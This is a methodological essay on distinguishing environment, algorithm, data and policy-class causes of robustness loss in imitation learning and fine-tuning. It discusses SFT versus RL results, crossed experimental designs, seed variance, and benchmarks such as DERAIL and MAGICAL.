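*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task, using an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. In the card game, the model must write an equation that uses the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always includes the current rule.

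Suppose the cards are a king, a 6 and two 4s. Under the training rule, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24 is correct. Under the new rule, the model could answer (13 − 6) × 4 − 4 = 24, but a model that has only learned to treat kings as 10 will still give the old equation.

In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city. It gives its moves as compass directions such as "north" during training and as turns such as "left" in the test. The table shows performance under the changed rules, before and after each kind of training. Performance is the share of games solved in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation.

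| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Most of the gap between RL and SFT comes from the damage done by SFT, although the paper's title suggests that the main result is how well RL generalizes. RL added between 3 and 11 percentage points, while SFT removed nearly 80 on navigation from text. The model could handle the changed rule quite well beforehand, so SFT must have made it lose or stop using an ability it already had. Part of the drop may be a matter of vocabulary, since a model that keeps answering "north" when it should answer "left" scores close to zero even if it still recognizes where the route turns.

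The gains from RL on navigation are larger than they look, because the model has to get many steps right in a row. If a route has ten steps and errors are independent, raising per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8% raises the chance of completing the whole route from about 12% to 42%.

Neither SFT nor RL training varied the rule. A model that reads the rule and one that ignores it would therefore do equally well in training, like the two policies in the kitchen where the cup always stood beside the bowl. Since both methods shared this limitation, it can't by itself explain why SFT reduced performance under the new rule while RL improved it. The method must have influenced which behavior the model learned.

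One plausible explanation is that SFT can change the model more than RL can. SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated answer even if the model would almost never have produced it. RL can only reward answers that the model already sometimes produces, so it may leave more of the earlier behavior intact. Chu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this directly, and the two methods also differ in other ways. In their version of RL, a program checks each answer and returns a message, and the model can then try again with its earlier attempts in view. This gives the model practice at correcting mistakes, which fixed demonstrations don't provide, and allowing more attempts improved generalization.

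Chu and colleagues applied RL only after fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, which taught it to answer in a stable format. They report that RL needed this first stage to achieve its gains. The comparison is therefore between continuing SFT and switching to RL, and it doesn't show what RL would do without demonstrations.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that SFT generalizes less well than RL in models that work with images and text, but looks for the cause in the training data. It proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the SFT examples, without changing the loss function. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's outputs than after RL.

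That evidence weakens any claim that RL is always better, but it doesn't contradict the results on changed rules, because a model can reason better on familiar kinds of problem and still lose more performance when the rules change. The two explanations also overlap. RL trains on the model's own attempts and gives more weight to the successful ones, so filtering the examples for SFT reproduces part of what RL does automatically.

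## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Comparing algorithms in one environment can show that the algorithm matters there, but not whether it matters as much in other environments. A crossed experiment can show both by training every algorithm in every environment while keeping the demonstration data, the policy class and the change made at test time the same.

### Two kitchens and two algorithms

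Suppose robots learn to pick up a cup. In one training kitchen, a bowl always stands next to the cup on the same side, so the bowl's position is a spurious feature. In another, someone puts the bowl in a random place before each demonstration. In each kitchen, one robot learns by behavior cloning and one by DAgger. DAgger can help even in the first kitchen, because the learner sometimes knocks the bowl aside and the expert's corrections still lead to the cup. All four policies are then tested in a third kitchen, where the bowl always stands on the other side of the cup. The table gives invented robustness losses, in percentage points of success rate.

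| Training kitchen | Behavior cloning | DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cup always beside the bowl | 60 | 20 |
| Bowl in a random place | 15 | 10 |

Changing both the kitchen and the algorithm lowers the loss from 60 to 10, so 50 points are avoidable. Changing only the kitchen removes 45 of those points, and changing only the algorithm removes 40. These add up to 85, more than 50, because the two changes prevent many of the same failures.

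The credit each change gets depends on which is made first. If a team randomizes the bowl and then switches to DAgger, randomizing adds 45 points and DAgger adds 5. If it switches to DAgger first, DAgger adds 40 and randomizing adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives 27.5 points for the environment and 22.5 for the algorithm, which add up to the total gain of 50. These averages, called Shapley values in game theory, divide the credit fairly, but a team would not measure either of them as the gain from a single change.

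Randomizing the bowl reduces the loss by 45 points under cloning but only 10 under DAgger. This 35-point difference is the interaction effect, and because of it, there is no single answer here to whether the environment or the algorithm is the cause. The environment matters a great deal to a team that uses cloning and rather little to a team that already uses DAgger. There would be a single answer if the losses under cloning and DAgger had been 60 and 40 points in the first kitchen and 30 and 10 in the second, because the kitchen would then account for 30 points and the algorithm for 20, whichever was changed first.

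The size of the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in points or as ratios. Randomizing the bowl divides the cloned policy's loss by 4, and DAgger divides it by 3 in the first kitchen. If these effects multiplied, both changes together would leave a loss of 5 points. The actual loss of 10 is not far off, so the overlap looks much milder as a ratio than in points. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

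Chen and colleagues, who trained a two-armed robot among distracting cubes, reported three of the four cells of such a design. Without the cubes, success was 23% with the original algorithm and training scene, 91% after a change to the scene alone and 88% after a change to the algorithm alone. They did not report the result of making both changes, but the interaction must be at least 56 points. Changing the scene raised success by 68 points under the original algorithm and could raise it by at most 12 under the new one, since success can't exceed 100%.

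### Keeping everything else the same

To change the environment without changing the task, an experimenter can vary only the parts of the observation that do not cause the expert's action. Bica and colleagues define their training environments as interventions of this kind, which can fix a variable at one value or only change how it varies. In a simulator, an experimenter can record the expert once and render the same episodes twice, once with the bowl beside the cup and once with it somewhere else. The expert's movements are then identical in both data sets, provided the bowl never gets in the way.

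*When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative* (2026) uses this kind of pairing in supervised learning. Each input has 3,124 numbers, and one block of them is spurious. The block's correlation with the label is 0.9, 0.5, 0 or −0.5, depending on the environment, while every other random draw stays the same. Using four levels instead of two shows whether the harm rises gradually or appears only when the feature predicts the label almost perfectly.

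The control kitchen should contain a bowl in random places, rather than no bowl. A policy trained without a bowl might fail the test because the bowl is unfamiliar, and that failure could look like reliance on a spurious feature.

DAgger's advantage comes through the extra labels it gathers, so it can't be compared with cloning on exactly the same data. For a fair comparison, the cloned policy should get the same number of extra labels, on states from the expert's own episodes. A second experiment would train a new network by plain cloning on DAgger's final data set. If that network does as well as DAgger, the advantage lies in which states the expert labeled, and access to the environment mattered because it supplied those states.

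Xing and colleagues came close to a crossed design when they varied camera viewpoints for three types of robot policy. But they deliberately used different settings for each type, so the scores cannot be compared between types.

An experiment can also vary the demonstrations as one of the crossed factors. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared four types of policy on a cheap robot arm that had to put a ball in a basket. The recordings began with idle frames, captured before the person moved. Diffusion policies trained on these recordings failed to leave the rest pose in 96% of trials, while ACT, a policy that predicts long chunks of actions, always started moving. Cutting the idle frames raised the diffusion policies' success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70 in matched comparisons.

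Removing the idle frames changed neither the task nor the training recipe, so the frames were a cause of the poor performance. But ACT worked despite them, so they hurt performance this much only in combination with some property of the diffusion policies. ACT and the diffusion policies differ in their losses, networks and chunk lengths, and we can't tell from this experiment which of these differences matters.

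### How much noise to expect

Suppose each of the four cells has 100 trials in the test kitchen and a success rate near 50%. The standard error of each cell is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The interaction combines four cells, so its standard error is √4 × 5 = 10 points, if the success rates in the training kitchens are known precisely. This is small enough to detect an interaction of 35 points, but not to reliably distinguish one of 10 points from noise. Halving the standard error would take 400 trials per cell.

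This covers only chance variation in the trials. Retraining the same method with a new random seed produces a different policy, whose true success rate may also differ. If that rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment with one policy per cell has a standard error of more than 30 points for the interaction. Testing ten policies per cell, with ten trials each, reduces the standard error to below 14 points without more trials in total.

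Results on real robots can be at least this noisy. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the study that supplied Cowling's robot results, reports that retesting the same policies changed the outcome at 40 of 120 ball placements. Two policies trained the same way on the same 100 demonstrations, but with different seeds, scored 6 and 0 out of 10, and the weaker one scored 0 again when retested. With 200 demonstrations, policies trained from the same two seeds scored 3 and 7, but the one that scored 7 scored 2 when retested six days later.

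### Predictions for each mechanism

For each mechanism, an experimenter can vary one property of the environment in steps and run at least two algorithms at every step.

| What to vary | If only the environment matters | If only the algorithm matters | If the two interact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of the dynamics (how fast a small displacement grows or shrinks by itself) | Errors rise equally for all learners as stability falls | One learner drifts more, by the same amount at every level of stability | Cloning and DAgger do equally well in stable systems and differ in unstable ones |
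| Spurious feature (how often it agrees with the expert's action) | All learners lose more as agreement rises | One learner loses more even when the feature is random | A gap between learners opens as agreement rises |
| Irrelevant observation dimensions (how many numbers say nothing about the task) | All learners lose equally as the number grows | The gap is the same with 0 extra numbers and with 500 | The gap grows with the number |
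| Dynamics after reward inference (how far they differ from the old ones) | New policies do badly even with the true reward | One method's reward is worse by the same amount under old and new dynamics | Two methods' rewards work equally well at first, and only one still works after the change |

The stability test needs at least one learner that can query the expert and one that can't, because Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no learner has a general guarantee in unstable systems without querying the expert. A baseline that applies zero control would also help, because in a stable system, a policy that ends up farther off course than this baseline has caused the instability itself.

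When adding irrelevant dimensions, the experimenter should keep the number of demonstrations fixed and use independent noise, because copies of useful variables would test spurious features instead. For the reward test, the experimenter should train every new policy with the same algorithm and the same amount of practice under the new dynamics. Otherwise, differences in practice could be mistaken for differences in the reward.

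### Small diagnostic tasks

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of very simple tasks that each test one ability or one known flaw, and used them to compare behavioral cloning, several implementations of GAIL and AIRL, and other methods, with 15 seeds each.

In one task, the agent has to reach the center of a 5 by 5 grid, and its observation contains its two coordinates and 20 numbers of pure noise. Cloning was nearly optimal. It also matched the expert at deciding which half of a list of 50 numbers had the larger sum, while most of the other methods did not. So irrelevant or numerous dimensions don't always hurt cloning more than other methods. But each learner received as many expert steps as training steps, 500,000 in all, so very few wrong rules would have fit the data. A robot learning from a few thousand images, each with 21,168 numbers, has far less data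 to rule out wrong rules. Repeating the tasks with much less data would better test whether extra dimensions lead cloning to learn them.

In the same grid, changing one variable may have had two effects. Freire and colleagues varied the number of noise dimensions from 5 to 500 for a method that learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of runs. Its average score was higher with 50 noise dimensions than with 5 or 500. They suspect that some noise kept the agent exploring, while a lot of it made the reward harder to learn.

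Another task isolates the effect of missing data. The expert starts at the top of a small tree and turns right twice to collect a reward of 2. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where turning left gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives -1. The demonstrations contain nothing about this branch, and every method that relied on them failed. Methods that learned a reward for actions did worse than random because the expert only turned right in the demonstrations. The method that compares runs solved the task easily because it could compare runs from the left branch.

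*DERAIL* also contains a clear case of an algorithm that fails only in some environments. In one task, an agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that is equally likely to reach the goal or lose 100, for an average of −49.5. Maximum entropy IRL, an early method, did badly because it treats lucky outcomes as if the expert could choose them. A later version that distinguishes the expert's choices from chance did well. The two versions make the same assumption in deterministic environments.

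The result that most complicates existing comparisons comes from three implementations of GAIL, tested on a pair of tasks in which the agent can end the episode early. Each step earns 1 point in one task and loses 1 point in the other. Two implementations were biased toward long episodes, so they matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random in the second. The third had the opposite bias. On Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, a bias toward long episodes would make an implementation look unusually good at balancing. A crossed experiment should therefore use episodes of fixed length and, if possible, two implementations of each algorithm.

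### Changing the test scene one factor at a time

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) compared cloning and GAIL on eight tasks in which a simulated robot moves through a flat workspace, in most cases to push colored blocks. Each policy learned from 10 demonstrations that all started from the same scene. The test scenes shifted everything slightly, rearranged the layout completely, or changed the friction or the blocks' colors, shapes or number.

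The table shows robustness losses calculated from the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard camera view turns and moves with the robot, and the alternative is a fixed view of the whole workspace.

| Method and view | Score in the original scene | Loss, slight shift | Loss, new layout | Loss, new colors | Loss, new shapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning, moving view | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
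| GAIL, moving view | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Cloning, fixed view | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| GAIL, fixed view | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A new layout lowered both methods' scores equally, so the algorithm seems not to be the cause, although with the fixed view both scores fell almost to zero and could hardly have fallen further. New colors lowered GAIL's scores far more than cloning's with the moving view, but about as much with the fixed view. Testing only one camera view would therefore have led to a different conclusion about the algorithm. The averages pool tasks of very different difficulty, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

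The training procedure affected some losses. By default, cloning trained on randomly shifted, rotated and recolored copies of the images. Without these copies, its loss under a slight shift rose from 0.08 to 0.18. Almost all of the benefit came from the shifts and rotations, and the recolored copies barely helped policies handle new colors.

Toyer and colleagues chose the demonstrations so that a person could infer the goal from them. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information for a learner that already knows about objects and colors, and that background knowledge is part of what the policies lack. But every policy trained in a single version of the scene, so the benchmark can't show how much more varied training would have helped. Adding a training condition that randomizes the blocks' colors would complete the crossed design.

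### Supplying the right answer

A substitution test replaces something the learner had to infer with the correct version, then measures the robustness loss again. The substitute can be the true reward, the true state or the expert's corrections, and each tests a different part of the process.

Training an agent on the true reward can test whether errors in the inferred reward cause the failure. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a simulated ant with two disabled legs scored less than half as much with the inferred reward as with the true one, because of errors in the inferred reward. If an agent with the true reward also fails, the inferred reward can't be the only problem, and the new task may be hard to learn.

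To test whether vision causes the fragility, the experimenter replaces the camera images with the true state, meaning the positions and speeds of the robot and the objects. If the policy becomes robust, it was probably relying on the wrong visual features. But the state also has far fewer dimensions than an image, so a second version should pad it with noise to the same length. If only the unpadded version is robust, the number of dimensions caused the fragility. If neither version is robust, small errors may be compounding, or the state itself may contain a spurious feature such as the previous action.

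One way to test whether the demonstrations lack examples of recovering from mistakes is to have the expert label the correct actions in states the learner reaches, as in DAgger, and retrain the learner with those labels added. A control learner is retrained with the same number of extra labels from states the expert reaches.

Testing each substitution alone can be misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a policy loses 60 points with neither change, 55 with the true state, 50 with corrections and 10 with both. Either remedy alone seems nearly useless because the other fault is enough to make the robot fail. In the two kitchens, by contrast, either remedy alone was nearly enough. Only testing both changes together distinguishes these cases.

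Cowling's results suggest another experiment, in which a person moves the arm out of its rest pose in every trial. With 200 demonstrations, the policies SmolVLA and π₀.₅ succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials. Counting only the trials in which the arm started to move, the rates were 71% and 73%, which suggests that nearly all of the gap came from failures to start. But the trials in which SmolVLA started might have been the easier ones, and starting every trial by hand would settle whether they were.

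### Training again with new seeds

Another test changes only the random seed used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models may still behave very differently under new conditions.

Fifty training runs of the same image classifier, each with a different random seed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

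D'Amour and colleagues take variation between seeds as the sign of underspecification, while a uniform drop suggests a structural mismatch between training and use. Both occurred here, but the average fell by 56 points, far more than the seeds differed from one another. Most of the drop therefore came from something all 50 models shared, which could be the photos, the network or the training method.

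Variation between seeds shows that the data allow more than one policy. If every seed fails in the same way, the data may still allow other policies, because the algorithm may select the same one every time. In the earlier example with the cup and the bowl, gradient descent from zero weights returns the policy that misses by 15 centimeters whatever the seed, even though the data allow any error from 0 to 30 centimeters and beyond.

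Varying the random seed can also help show which stage of training causes differences. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and then fine-tuned each of them 20 times. Performance on a sentence-similarity task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between the models' gender associations for jobs and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The same nested design would suit robot policies that start from a pretrained model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) separates the effects of the starting weights and the order of the training data and finds them equally influential. In the most extreme case, changing one of them altered accuracy under new conditions by more than 90 points.

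Similar variation appears on real robots. In Cowling's study, four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations started to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials, while their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%. Held-out data could not have identified the policy that started every time, because demonstrations never include an arm that fails to start.

Picking the most robust seed after testing isn't a reliable solution either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared each seed's provable resistance to small image changes on two test sets. The results agreed strongly for handwritten digits, but on a data set called Mars Frost the correlation was as low as 31%.

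In a comparison between methods, the difference has to be large relative to the variation between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation that this variation raises the evidence needed to call one model better than another. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) checks for this in a planning task by training five independent pairs of networks, one of each pair with a symmetry built in and one without. It finds that the gap in robustness comes from the architecture rather than a lucky seed. It also warns against judging by the ratio of error in unfamiliar conditions to error in familiar ones. In one run this ratio was inflated to 5.45 because the error in familiar conditions was only 2.0 degrees.

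### A transfer test with three kinds of training

Settling the dispute over sensitive directions in images would take a separate crossed experiment, because each existing transfer test covers only part of it. Korkmaz's Atari policies all came from DDQN and its close variants. Kalra and colleagues used five quite different cloning methods, but all with the same type of image network, and they included no policy trained on a reward or by IRL.

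In a fuller test, the experimenter would train policies on the game's reward, by cloning, and by IRL, using the same games and pairing each method with a convolutional network and with a transformer. Five seeds for each of the six combinations would give 30 policies per game. The experimenter would then take a sensitive direction from each policy and test it on the others, using Korkmaz's random-noise control and impact score.

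The comparison then depends on what the two policies have in common. The table shows when each explanation predicts that directions will transfer.

| What differs between the two policies | The game is responsible | The training signal is responsible | The network design is responsible | Chance in one training run is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the seed | yes | yes | yes | no |
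| Training signal | yes | no | yes | no |
| Network design | yes | yes | no | no |
| Training signal and network design | yes | no | no | no |
| Only the game | no | yes | yes | no |

The row in which both the signal and the network differ is the most informative about the environment, because a shared weakness could then come only from the game. Transfer between games is ambiguous evidence, since Atari games may share image statistics. Redrawing one game with new graphics but the same rules would separate the effects of the images and the dynamics.

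The demonstrations should come from a separate demonstrator, ideally a person, because policies cloned from one of the reward-trained policies may inherit its weak spots by copying its choices. The experimenter should choose a length for the added direction that causes moderate harm, since in a game like Pong almost any systematic change leads to the worst possible score. Transfer varied with the search method in earlier studies, so the experimenter should also use at least two ways of finding directions.

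The experimenter could adapt the relabeling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues to test whether a direction carries useful information about the game, which transfer alone doesn't show. They would alter each recorded frame slightly to push the original policy toward a randomly chosen action, label the frame with that action, and train a new policy on the result. If the new policy picks the expert's action on unaltered frames more often than chance, the alterations must contain information that predicts good play.

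### Results that would count against each explanation

Policies should match as closely as possible before their losses are compared. They should have similar scores in normal conditions, the same network size and image processing, and the same number of expert labels, and they should execute the same number of actions between observations. Each method should get the same amount of tuning. Practice in the environment is harder to match because cloning uses none, so it should be a separate factor. An IRL method that learns only from recordings can be compared with cloning, and one that practices in the environment can be compared with GAIL. Every policy should start its test episodes from the same positions.

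| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| The environment | Removing the suspected feature or instability from training leaves the loss unchanged for every algorithm |
| The algorithm | Learners with different losses and different access to the environment all lose the same amount |
| The demonstration data | Adding recoveries or more varied scenes to the recordings doesn't reduce the loss |
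| The policy class | Changing the network, the inputs or the chunk length makes no difference |
| An interaction | Each change has the same effect whether or not the other is present |

These null results count as evidence only if the experiments could have detected a difference. With 100 trials per cell, an estimated interaction of 5 points has a 95% range from about −15 to 25. That range includes both no interaction and one in which randomizing the bowl helps a cloned policy 25 points more than it helps DAgger.
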